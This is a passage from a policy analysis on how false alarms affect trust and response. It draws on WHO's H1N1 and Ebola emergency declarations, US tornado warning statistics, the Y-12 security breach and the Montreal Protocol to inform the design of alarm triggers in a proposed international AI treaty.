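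Some governments had signed advance vaccine contracts that took effect at Phase 6. They therefore committed public money based on a scientific finding about where the virus was spreading, before anyone knew how dangerous it was. France ordered 94 million doses and cancelled 50 million of them in January 2010.

The early evidence was alarming. In a study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. Governments had spent years preparing for a different virus, the H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections. In August 2009, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 Americans would die. The middle of that range was about five times the later estimate of US deaths, but countries had to order vaccine well before they could know this.

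When Chan declared the pandemic over in August 2010, laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide. Comparing that count with the hundreds of thousands of people ordinary flu kills each year makes the pandemic look misleadingly small, because the figures for ordinary flu are statistical estimates and most people who die of flu are never tested. In 2012, a team led by Fatimah Dawood of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the new virus had killed about 284,500 people in its first year, with a range from 151,700 to 575,400. This was fifteen times the confirmed count, though still no more than ordinary flu may kill in a year. The victims were much younger than usual, however. In the US, 87% were under 65, and working-age adults were twelve times as likely to die of flu as in a typical season.

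This was therefore only partly a false alarm. WHO was right that a pandemic was coming. The mistake was about severity, which WHO had no consistent way of expressing. It also confused people about what "pandemic" meant. One of its web pages described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although the official definition depended only on spread. WHO then changed some pages without notice or explanation, and critics suspected it of quietly loosening the definition so that it could declare a pandemic.

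### Who advised WHO, and who paid them

In June 2010, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly adopted a report by Paul Flynn, a British Labour politician, which accused WHO and governments of secrecy, wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. That month, the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that scientists who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from it. WHO had not disclosed those ties.

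WHO had also kept the names of the emergency committee's members secret. Five of them and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest, none of which WHO considered serious enough to exclude anyone. It published the names and declared interests only when the pandemic was over, after people had spent more than a year guessing who the experts were and who was paying them.

Fineberg's committee found no evidence that companies had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. Its members had seen internal documents and interviewed staff, advisers and industry representatives. They pointed out that WHO had delayed Phase 6 until the spread was undeniable, whereas an organisation trying to activate vaccine contracts would be expected to declare it early. Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Nears Final Review of WHO Performance on H1N1 Pandemic* (2011) reported that a preliminary version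 of the committee's report had cleared WHO of malfeasance before the committee considered outside comments.

The review had its own conflict of interest, because John Mackenzie, who had chaired the emergency committee, was at first a member of the review committee. He had to resign from it partway through. The review's finding also covers only influence that leaves evidence. A scientist who has worked with vaccine makers for years may sincerely overrate vaccines without anyone applying pressure. But the reviewers noted that public-health officials generally prefer to err on the side of safety, so officials with no financial ties could have made the same decisions. The decisions themselves are therefore poor evidence of corruption.

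WHO wanted secrecy to protect its experts from outside pressure. This is easier to defend for a committee that meets for a day than for one that serves through a long pandemic. The technical body of an AI treaty would face the same problem, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work, or used to work, for their developers. It could hardly exclude them all, but it could publish their interests when it appointed them and keep anyone with a direct stake out of the final decision. WHO has become more open about its experts. In May 2026, the Director-General introduced the emergency committee's chair, Lucille Blumberg, at a press briefing the day after the committee first met (WHO (2026)).

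### Ebola spreads for months before the alarm

Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak to WHO in March 2014. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned early about the outbreak, and WHO called it unprecedented at a press conference in April. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, did not declare an emergency until 8 August. Countries had reported 932 deaths by 4 August, and the epidemic eventually killed about 11,300 people. More than 90% of the reported deaths came after the declaration. Nobody knows how many of those deaths an earlier declaration would have prevented, since the epidemic kept growing for some time after this one.

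WHO set up an independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, to find out what had gone wrong. In May 2015, the panel still could not explain why warnings from May to July 2014 had not led to an adequate response, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce Ebola response* (2015). The panel's final report, published in July (Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, 2015), found that experienced staff had warned headquarters, but either their messages had not reached senior leaders or the leaders had not grasped their importance. WHO's leaders seemed to have hoped that good diplomacy would be enough.

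The panel also blamed governments. By November 2014, only 64 states had told WHO that they could detect and respond to outbreaks as the regulations required. Another 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not replied. During the epidemic, more than 40 countries imposed restrictions that went beyond WHO's recommendations and significantly interfered with international traffic. These restrictions hurt the affected countries' economies and made it harder to bring in staff and supplies.

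### Did the criticism of 2009 cause the delay?

The panel's list of reasons for the delay includes the criticism WHO had received for declaring an emergency over H1N1. This is the best evidence for the claim, because the panel had interviewed senior WHO staff. CMAJ, the journal of the Canadian Medical Association, went further, describing WHO as "smarting from criticism that it had been alarmist". But the panel named many other causes and did not rank them.

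The claim is also plausible because WHO had some of the same leaders during both outbreaks. Chan was in charge both times, and Keiji Fukuda, one of the main public faces of WHO's flu response, was still a senior official in 2014. That June, he warned her that the affected countries could see an emergency declaration as a "hostile act".

Internal messages from June 2014 point mainly to other motives for the delay. The Associated Press obtained emails and memos showing that senior staff resisted a declaration about two months before Chan made one. Their reasons included fear of angering African governments and hurting their economies (CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*), and concerns about mining interests and the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca (CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*). Neither outlet lists the swine flu criticism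 among the reasons. Sylvie Briand, who directed WHO's department for epidemic diseases, doubted that a declaration would help at that stage. A WHO spokeswoman later denied that politics played a role and said people had misread the documents.

Officials rarely write down that they are afraid of looking foolish again, so the absence of swine flu from their written reasons proves little about whether it influenced them. But the reasons they did write down would have been enough to delay a declaration.

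On 5 May 2014, while Ebola was spreading, Chan declared an international emergency over polio. This is harder to reconcile with the claim that criticism over swine flu made WHO slow to act on Ebola, because a leader too afraid of criticism to raise any alarm would not have made the declaration. But polio was a safer subject, since governments had been trying to eradicate it for decades and few people would have called the warning alarmist. The criticism may have made WHO avoid only the alarms it expected people to dispute.

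| Explanation for the delay | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism over swine flu | The panel lists it, and the same people were in charge | WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 |
| Fear of harming or angering affected countries | The June messages mention it, and many countries did impose restrictions | WHO denied that politics played a role |
| Misjudgement of the disease | Earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small and contained | By June, this was already the deadliest on record |
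| Budget cuts | WHO had no core funds for emergencies | A declaration itself costs little |
| Weakness of the regional office | CMAJ reports staff cuts there | Its senior staff proposed stronger action in June |

WHO's budget had lost about a third of its purchasing power since 2000, according to the panel. This helps explain the weak response more than the late declaration. An organisation with fewer staff in the field learns about an outbreak later, but by June WHO had enough information for its own officials to argue over a declaration. CIDRAP's *Documents shed new light on WHO's slow Ebola response* reports that senior officials in the African regional office were asking headquarters for stronger action, which makes it hard to put most of the blame on that office.

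Fear of economic harm is the best-supported explanation for the delay. Stocking said in CMAJ's *Global health response to crises needs reform* (2015) that travel bans "frighten people out of declaring" and also get in the way of the response. Occupational Health & Safety's *Absorbing the Lessons of WHO's Ebola Response* (2015) went further, reporting that the bans had helped delay the declaration. The panel treats the bans and the delay as separate failures, but the expectation of bans could well have contributed to the delay. Officials who feared bans in June correctly predicted how other countries would behave, even if they were wrong to keep quiet.

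The criticism over swine flu therefore probably contributed to the delay without being its main cause. Without it, WHO's leaders would still have had most of their reasons to wait. In the usual cry-wolf effect, people stop heeding warnings, but here WHO became reluctant to issue them. A study of how people respond to warnings would miss this harm because there would be no warning to study.

Some of that harm was avoidable. WHO could not have known in April 2009 how severe the flu would be, but it could have published its experts' interests and explained what it meant by a pandemic. Governments could also have acted on Fineberg's recommendations. Stocking's panel concluded that the world would have been in a far better position to face Ebola if they had.

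### A missing middle level

The panel also objected that an emergency declaration was all or nothing. It wanted an intermediate level to alert other countries earlier in a crisis. WHO (2015) replied that a review committee would discuss the idea, but no such level existed when COVID-19 appeared.

The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to discuss the new coronavirus but could not agree on whether it was an emergency. Several members thought it was too early to declare a full emergency and complained that they could only say yes or no. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus waited until 30 January to declare one. In that week, confirmed cases in China rose from under 600 to more than 7,700. An intermediate alert would have let the committee say it believed the danger was serious but uncertain.

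It might not have saved much time. An independent panel requested by WHO's member states called February 2020 a lost month, because many countries waited to see what would happen even after the full alarm. Many took strong measures only in March, after Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic. That word had no legal force under the regulations but got more attention than the formal declaration.

In July 2022, the committee disagreed again, this time over mpox, a disease that usually causes a painful rash and was spreading in dozens of countries that had rarely or never seen it. Nine members opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it. Tedros declared one anyway, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's backing. The rules allowed this because the committee only advises. If an organisation needs agreement to act, a split committee can paralyse it. A single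 decision-maker can still act, but has to take the blame alone if the alarm turns out to be false.

### The new level goes on top

Governments changed the scale in June 2024, and the amendments took effect in September 2025. They added a "pandemic emergency" above the ordinary emergency, which is now the second-highest alert, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat*. The text published by the Council of the European Union defines a pandemic emergency as an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also be overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be likely to, and it must require a stronger international response.

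Stocking's panel had asked for a level below the ordinary emergency, but governments added one above it. A committee facing the same situation as in January 2020 would still have to choose between declaring an emergency and declaring nothing. The new level may help indirectly, because if it is kept for the worst pandemics, a Director-General can declare an ordinary emergency without seeming to predict such a pandemic.

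The amendments took effect without every state ratifying them, because they bind each state that does not reject them within ten months of receiving notice. A state that objects exempts only itself, whereas under the test-ban treaty's simplified procedure an objection sends the change to the full conference. This makes updates much easier but lets an important country opt out.

The United States rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations in July 2025. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that they threatened American sovereignty. In June 2024, under the previous president, the State Department had said that the same text maintained full respect for the sovereignty of individual states (Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*). The other countries can still use the new alert level for disease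 among themselves, but an AI treaty would lose most of its value if the United States or China could opt out of each lower training limit.

### What a graded alarm can fix

A graded alarm lets experts warn of a moderate probability of danger without claiming to be sure. In the worked example, a cut in the training limit costs 1, a disaster costs 50, and a false alarm costs another 4 in lost trust. With a single alarm, states should act when the chance of danger is above 9.3%. Suppose the treaty adds a lower level that brings extra inspections, costs 0.1, averts a fifth of the loss from a disaster and does not damage trust. States should then use the lower level from 1% and move to the full cut at about 11%. This gives them some protection between 1% and 9.3%, where they would do nothing under a single alarm.

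The lower level loses its benefit if people react to it as they would to the full alarm. If a false alert at the lower level also reduces trust by 4, using that level is better than doing nothing only above 29%, where the full cut is already the better choice. States would then never have a reason to use the lower level. Travel bans could have the same effect in health. If countries close their borders at the first mild alert, governments will fear that alert as much as a full emergency.

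The swine flu case also shows that a graded scale is not enough by itself. WHO had six pandemic phases in 2009, and Fineberg's committee called the scale needlessly complex because it had more stages than distinct responses. The phases measured spread, while the public wanted to know about severity. An AI treaty could repeat this mistake if its levels measured the amount of computation while governments worried about what the models could do. A few levels would be better, each with its own response, such as reporting, then closer inspection, then a lower training limit.

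A middle level can also give officials an excuse to delay declaring a full emergency. In June 2014, WHO officials might have used it to alert donors two months earlier, but they might also have cited it as proof that they had acted and put off the full emergency even longer. Requiring the committee to meet again within a fixed number of days after a middle-level alert would reduce this risk.

The Ebola epidemic of 2026 is the first major test of the new scale. On 15 May, the Democratic Republic of the Congo confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. Two days later, Tedros declared an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) counted eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases in the Congo by then, and two confirmed cases in Uganda. Tedros was the first Director-General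 to declare an emergency before convening the committee, which met on 19 May and agreed with both decisions. The new scale let WHO describe the danger as high in the region and low worldwide, a distinction it had failed to make clearly in 2009. Tedros may have acted faster because of the new top level, the memory of 2014, or both.

The epidemic still became one of the worst on record. By 17 November, the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The virus had been circulating undetected for some time, so even an alarm two days after confirmation came late. WHO calls rising insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks before 17 November, 452 happened outside treatment centres, which suggests health workers were still finding many patients too late.

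Help from abroad was also slow. Olayinka Stephen Ilesanmi, an epidemiologist who worked on the West African epidemic, argues in allAfrica's *Delayed International Support Has Hampered Efforts to Contain and Treat Ebola* (2026) that the delay made the outbreak harder to contain. Three days after the declaration, WHO had released $3.9 million from its emergency fund. Governments can learn quickly from a purely advisory alarm that money and staff are needed, but they still have to decide to send them.

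## US tornado warnings: what false alarms do to trust

WHO declares an emergency only once every few years, too rarely for anyone to measure how a false alarm affects the response to the next one. Tornado warnings provide far better data. About 1,200 tornadoes strike the United States each year, and the National Weather Service has records of its warnings going back to 1986. Roughly three in four warnings are false alarms. Researchers have used these records, along with surveys and experiments, to look for the cry-wolf effect, and they disagree about how large it is.

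### How forecasters keep score

Forecasters use two main measures. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no tornado follows. The probability of detection is the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about. People easily confuse the false alarm ratio with the share of harmless storms that lead to a warning. For the test in the worked example, 84% of alarms were false, while 10% of harmless cases led to an alarm.

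Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, worked out how often a warning came before the tornado touched down:

| Year | Tornadoes with a warning beforehand |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 26% |
| 1995 | 53% |
| 2003 | 72% |
| 2011 | 70% |
| 2014 | 47% |
| 2016 | 50% |

The early improvement probably came from a new radar network and from forecasters becoming more willing to issue warnings. The false alarm ratio fell only slowly over the same years and was still near 75% around 2010.

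False alarms take up people's time even when they don't reduce trust. Sutter and Erickson (2010), in *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, estimated that Americans spent an average of 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion a year. The Weather Service issued warnings for whole counties until October 2007, when it began drawing them around individual storms.

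### Do false alarms kill?

The best evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from casualty records. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes in different parts of the country from 1986 to 2004, using a regression to hold constant other factors such as the strength of the tornado and the length of the advance warning. Where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between places, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more.

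These figures measure actual harm, whereas most other studies rely on what people tell an interviewer. But casualty records do not show whether the victims had ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may also differ from other places in ways the economists did not measure.

Many forecasters thought the disasters of 2011 confirmed the finding. That April, tornadoes killed 252 people in Alabama. Almost 80% of the warnings in Birmingham had been false, and the local meteorologist James Spann told The Christian Science Monitor that "a high false alarm ratio in 2011 killed people" (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*). In May, a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, although forecasters had warned of it in good time. The Weather Service concluded that false alarms had contributed to the deaths there too. But people studied both places because so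 many had died there, and nobody can say how many residents would have taken shelter if fewer warnings had been false.

### Most people leave again

Evidence from hurricanes is more reassuring. In 1996, the governor of South Carolina twice ordered people to leave the coast, for hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports a survey that Dow and Susan Cutter began less than two weeks after Fran, in which they interviewed 271 residents outside shops in two South Carolina towns. Of those they interviewed in the state, 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, the stronger storm, so one needless evacuation had not kept people at home the next time.

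When asked about a future hurricane, about a third of respondents said they would leave, 48% said it depended, and 21% said they would stay. Few of those who would stay blamed false alarms, and 81% of them had not left for either storm anyway.

Between 15% and 18% of residents named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source, compared with 6% to 8% for the governor's office. Dow and Cutter concluded that officials had lost much of their credibility, but had no survey from before Bertha to show that the false alarms were responsible. Residents may instead have had better access to storm data than in earlier years and used it to judge the danger for themselves. Governments with their own intelligence agencies could likewise treat alarms from a treaty's technical body as one source among several.

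### Few people know how often warnings are wrong

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 adults in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with five years of warning records for their counties. On average, respondents thought 39% of local tornado warnings were false. The true average was about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. People in counties with higher false alarm rates did not give higher estimates.

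Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The Weather Service counts a warning as false if a tornado strikes outside the warned area or period, or if nobody can confirm one. In an earlier survey of 804 people, which Lim and colleagues cite, some respondents considered it a near miss when a tornado changed direction, while others thought a false alarm meant a siren going off by accident. People who shelter from a violent storm may also never learn whether a tornado touched down a few miles away.

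The actual false alarm ratio had no detectable effect on whether people said they had taken protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by about 0.8% for each additional percentage point in their estimate. This may be because people who take shelter every time have more chances to notice when nothing happens. After a false alarm, people mostly felt relief, and 58% said they would be more likely to follow future warnings, though 44% said they would be more critical of them.

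These findings depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and other surveys suggest the opposite. In the survey of 804 people, residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, even though they could not estimate the ratio either. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found that false alarms and missed tornadoes each reduced people's trust in the Weather Service and their willingness to respond. The cry-wolf effect is therefore probably real, but other factors matter more. In the regressions that Lim and colleagues reviewed, false alarms and demographic traits together explained less than 20% of the variation in who took protective action.

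### Sixty nights of road salt

In an experiment, the researcher decides who gets the false alarms, so differences between places cannot distort the result. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked students to play the manager of a company that salts icy roads. On each of 60 simulated nights, salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted in a frost cost $5,000 (LeClerc 2014, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*). The action level, meaning the chance of frost above which salting cost less on average, was therefore 20%.

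A computer program advised most students when to salt. It recommended salting when the chance of frost was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the student. Half of the students who received this advice also saw the probability of frost. LeClerc analysed the decisions of 354 students, after excluding those who seemed not to take the task seriously or who salted every night.

| Adviser recommends salt from | False alarm ratio | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Cost per night with advice only | Cost per night with advice and probability |
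|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | $1,042 | $997 |

Trust was lower when the adviser raised more false alarms, but the difference between the most and least alarm-prone advisers was less than half a point. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* calls the effect moderate and the finding the first controlled evidence of its kind for weather decisions. Students who had the most alarm-prone adviser and were given no probabilities did no better than a separate group with no adviser.

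Raising the adviser's threshold from 20% to 30% saved $16 a night, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Adding the probability to the 20% adviser's recommendations saved $59, and students followed the advice more often.

The adviser that waited for a 40% chance of frost had the highest trust rating, but students followed its advice less often than that of the 20% and 30% advisers. LeClerc suspects that its missed frosts made them less willing to follow it. A technical body could make the same mistake by issuing so few alarms that governments think well of it but get little help from it.

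Two findings from LeClerc's earlier experiments matter for a treaty. First, students who began with the less accurate forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. Second, when salting was worthwhile from a 17% chance of frost, students who saw probabilities between 17% and 23% salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, apparently because a chance of about one in five looked too small to act on.

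The technical body in the worked example would face this problem, since its alarm meant only a 15.5% chance of danger. It could publish that probability next to the 2% action level governments had agreed on, so that ministers could see the risk was well above it. LeClerc's students made their best decisions when they had both a recommendation and a probability. But they were deciding whether to salt roads, with only a few dollars at stake and no company lobbying them against it.

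### Guards who stopped listening

Psychologists who study automated alarms distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (trusting that all is well when it is silent). In a 2007 experiment, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance. Other studies that LeClerc reviews found that people respond more slowly to an alarm that is often false, but are more tolerant if they can tell what set it off.

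An extreme case occurred at Y-12, a site in Tennessee where the US government stores uranium for nuclear weapons. On 28 July 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, set off alarms as they cut through three fences and reached the building that holds highly enriched uranium. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), one officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another pointed a camera at the fence but did not notice the intruders in the picture. When the protesters hammered on the wall, the guards took them for maintenance workers.

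Guards at Y-12 dealt with hundreds of false alarms every month (Dillon, Burns and John, *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems from a Risk Analysis*, 2018). A new security system had made the problem worse. It was more sensitive than the old one, but the site had kept its old sensors for lack of money. False and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25% when the system came into use, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015).

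False alarms were only one of several causes. A fixed camera covering the spot had been broken for about six months, and workers often turned up at night without notice. A senior official said only that false alarms, along with the habit of using guards to make up for broken equipment, "may have led to complacency".

Over the following two years, false and nuisance alarms made up just over 35% of all alarms at Y-12. That is less than half the false alarm ratio for tornado warnings, so the number of alarms may matter as much as the share that are false. Counties in the survey by Lim and colleagues averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years. A guard at Y-12 heard far more alarms than that in a week, and real intruders almost never came.

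People also switch off alarms that bother them too often. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in 2010, had for a year kept a gas alarm from sounding automatically so it would not wake people at night.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed tornadoes

After the disasters of 2011, the Weather Service came under pressure to reduce false alarms. Its false alarm ratio fell in 2012, but so did its probability of detection. Forecasters warned of about two thirds of tornadoes in advance before 2012, but only about half from 2013 to 2016. When they did warn in advance, they gave people an average of 15.6 minutes, down from 18.8 minutes between 1986 and 2011.

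Brooks and Correia explain the change with signal detection theory. Suppose forecasters score every storm by how strongly the evidence points to a tornado, and issue a warning when the score is above a threshold. Storms that produce tornadoes score higher on average, but their scores overlap with those of other storms. Better radar or better science shrinks this overlap, which can reduce both false alarms and missed tornadoes. If forecasters only raise the threshold, they issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes.

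Let *d* be the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and let Φ(*x*) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. Forecasters then detect 1 − Φ(*t* − *d*) of tornadoes and issue false alarms for 1 − Φ(*t*) of harmless storms. Brooks and Correia assume that one in ten of the storms forecasters consider will produce a tornado, and put *d* between 1 and 1.35 for 2008 to 2011. With *d* at 1.2, the model gives these results for 1,000 storms:

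| | Threshold of 0.79 (like 2008–2011) | Threshold of 1.2 (like 2013–2016) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tornadoes detected, out of 100** | 66 | 50 |
| **False alarms** | 194 | 104 |
| **False alarm ratio** | 75% | 67% |

With the higher threshold, forecasters avoid 90 false alarms but miss 16 more tornadoes, so they avoid between five and six false alarms for each additional miss. The higher threshold is worthwhile only if a missed tornado does less harm than those false alarms, and Brooks and Correia know of no study that has estimated both harms.

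They infer the change in threshold from the pattern of warnings and cite no order to forecasters. But severe thunderstorm warnings, which were not under the same pressure, hardly changed in 2012. Forecasters also shortened the standard tornado warning from 45 to 30 minutes, which explains part of the drop in detection.

Most of the additional misses were weak tornadoes, so the increase in misses overstates the harm. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024) point out in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* that the Weather Service's official targets for detection and false alarms are the same however strong a tornado is.

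Whether the change saved lives depends on the size of the cry-wolf effect. If Simmons and Sutter are right, people should have become more willing to take shelter, which would make up for some of the missed tornadoes. If Lim and colleagues, who advise forecasters to issue a warning when in doubt, are right, the public gained little beyond the time it saved.

### How much of this applies to governments

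An AI treaty would produce two kinds of alarm. One would come from devices that monitor chips, which might send inspectors hundreds of signals a month, nearly all of them harmless. Y-12 is a good guide to these. The inspectors would need working equipment, advance notice of maintenance and a quick way to find out what caused each signal. Making the devices more sensitive without giving inspectors more time to check the signals could make a real violation easier to miss.

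The tornado evidence applies less directly to alarms that could lower a training limit, because those alarms would be much rarer. Simmons and Sutter could study many years of warnings, whereas a technical body might raise three alarms in a decade. If 84% of its alarms are false, as in the worked example, there is a 60% chance that the first three will all be false, even if the experts make no mistakes. Governments might then lose trust before the body raised a correct alarm, and LeClerc's students did not regain their trust after losing it.

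False alarms would also be harder to identify under an AI treaty. A tornado warning does not stop the tornado, but a lower training limit may prevent the disaster, so the absence of a disaster would not show that the alarm was false.

Residents of the Southeast thought their tornado warnings were much more accurate than they were. Governments would probably underestimate the accuracy of AI alarms, because companies that had lost money would remind them of every alarm that seemed false, much as critics of AI companies still bring up GPT-2. Officials could study the evidence more carefully than a family with minutes to reach a shelter, but they would also have more to gain from rejecting it.

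When false alarms make households slightly less trusting, a few more of them stay out of the shelter, but the rest are still safe. Under the MIRI draft, a single veto ends an emergency limit for everyone, so a small loss of trust may have no effect, or it may lead one government to veto the limit and remove the whole protection. In the worked example, the loss depends on how long the distrust lasts. If a false alarm led states to ignore one later alarm of the same strength, they would lose 6.75 on balance, which is below the 8 at which tightening stops being worthwhile. Ignoring two would put the loss well above 8.

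One memorable error could also outweigh the rest of the record. Forecasters across the United States changed their warning threshold within about a year of the 2011 disasters, although the false alarm ratio had been high for decades. A treaty body might become too cautious after one expensive false alarm, or too quick to act after one missed trigger. Governments could make this less likely by changing the action level only on a fixed schedule. They should also judge the body on both kinds of error, because a body judged only on false alarms can improve its score by raising no alarms.

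## The ozone layer and the year 2000 bug: when prevention looks unnecessary

When states lower a training limit and no disaster follows, that alone doesn't show whether the alarm was correct. Other evidence can settle the question, as it did for the ozone layer. In 1987, governments agreed to restrict the chemicals that destroy it, and later research proved them right. In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the year 2000 bug, which then did little harm, and people still argue about whether the spending prevented a disaster.

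### How a correct alarm comes to look false

In the worked example, a technical body makes 10,000 decisions with an imperfect test and raises 1,160 alarms, of which 180 are correct. Suppose that states tighten the limit after every alarm, that this always works, and that a real danger always ends in disaster if they do nothing. No disaster then follows any of the alarms. Someone who counts an alarm as correct only when disaster follows will get the record badly wrong:

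| | What happened | What people see |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct alarms** | 180 | 0 |
| **False alarms** | 980 | 1,160 |
| **Missed dangers** | 20 | 20 |

By this count, the experts have never been right, and the only visible disasters are the ones they missed. Their record would look better if the treaty worked less well. If tightening the treaty failed to prevent disaster half the time, disasters would follow 90 of the alarms, and people would remember the experts' warnings.

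Over 10,000 decisions, the small number of misses would show that the test was useful, because a body that raised the same number of alarms at random would miss about 177 dangers. But a real body might make only ten such decisions in its lifetime, and would probably see no disaster whether or not its test worked.

Some writers call the problem discussed here the "preparedness paradox" to distinguish it from the "prevention paradox". The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the latter phrase in 1981 to describe how a measure can do a lot for a population while offering little to each person who takes part. Most drivers who wear a seat belt would have been fine without it, but researchers can still show that seat belts work by comparing millions of drivers who wear them with others who do not. No such comparison was possible for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because there is only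 one ozone layer.

### Signing before the cause was settled

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. From the late 1970s, ozone over Antarctica dropped suddenly each spring. The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon recalls in Drollette (2023), *Interview with Susan Solomon*, that this ozone hole was "way outside all the predictions" and did a lot to win countries' support.

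Scientists disagreed about what caused the ozone hole. Some blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others thought natural changes in air currents could explain part or all of it. In August 1987, two NASA research aircraft began flying from southern Chile towards Antarctica to find out. They were still flying on 16 September, when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. That same day, one of the aircraft entered the hole and measured chlorine monoxide at about 500 times the normal level while ozone fell sharply (Zurer, 1988, *Studies on Ozone Destruction Expand Beyond Antarctic*).

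The delegates may have known some of the early results. Adrian Tuck, the expedition's project scientist, wrote thirty years later that the results had an immediate impact on the Montreal meeting (Tuck, 2017, *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on*). But the scientists had not yet publicly settled what caused the hole. In a newspaper report of 2 October (Papers Past, New Zealand), NASA scientists still gave a role to both chemistry and air currents. On 5 September, they had seen ozone fall dramatically within 24 hours, too fast for any chemical process they could think of. They also called it premature to speculate about what the hole meant for the rest of the world.

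The debate was over by the following May, when researchers met in Colorado to compare their findings. Zurer points out that a 1986 expedition had already collected all the key data, but many sceptics changed their minds only after the much larger set of measurements from 1987. A treaty's technical body may likewise have enough evidence to justify a decision well before it has enough to persuade its critics.

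Governments therefore signed the treaty on a strong suspicion, and at first made only modest commitments, to freeze CFC consumption at its 1986 level from July 1989 and halve it by mid-1998. Peter Usher of the UN Environment Programme warned in 1988 that this would not repair the ozone hole. The hole had formed with about 3 parts per billion of chlorine in the atmosphere, and the treaty would let that rise to 6 or 7. The alarm was correct, but the 1987 agreement was too weak a response. If governments had been unable to strengthen it, the outcome could have been much like that of a missed trigger.

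### Adjustments that bind everyone

The drafters had expected the science to change. Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties must review their controls at least every four years, after hearing from panels of experts in science, technology and economics. The first review was due in 1990, but the UN Environment Programme brought it forward because of the bad news from Antarctica.

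After a review, the parties may adjust the limits on any substance the treaty already covers. The procedure has four steps:

1. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before they meet.
2. The parties try to agree by consensus.
3. If they cannot, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
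4. The decision binds every party, normally six months after the official notice of it goes out.

No parliament has to ratify an adjustment, and a country that voted against it must still comply. The parties have used this power at seven meetings, from London in 1990 to Quito in 2018. For developed countries, the permitted consumption of the main CFCs changed as follows, as a share of the 1986 level:

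| Year | 1987 agreement | After adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 100% | 100% |
| 1994 | 80% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 0, except for essential uses |
| 1999 | 50% | 0, except for essential uses |

The expert panels only advise, so this is an advisory trigger, but it is stronger than most because no single government can block the change or exempt itself from it. By contrast, the MIRI draft would let either the US or China end an emergency limit alone, and the WHO's rules let each country reject an amendment for itself.

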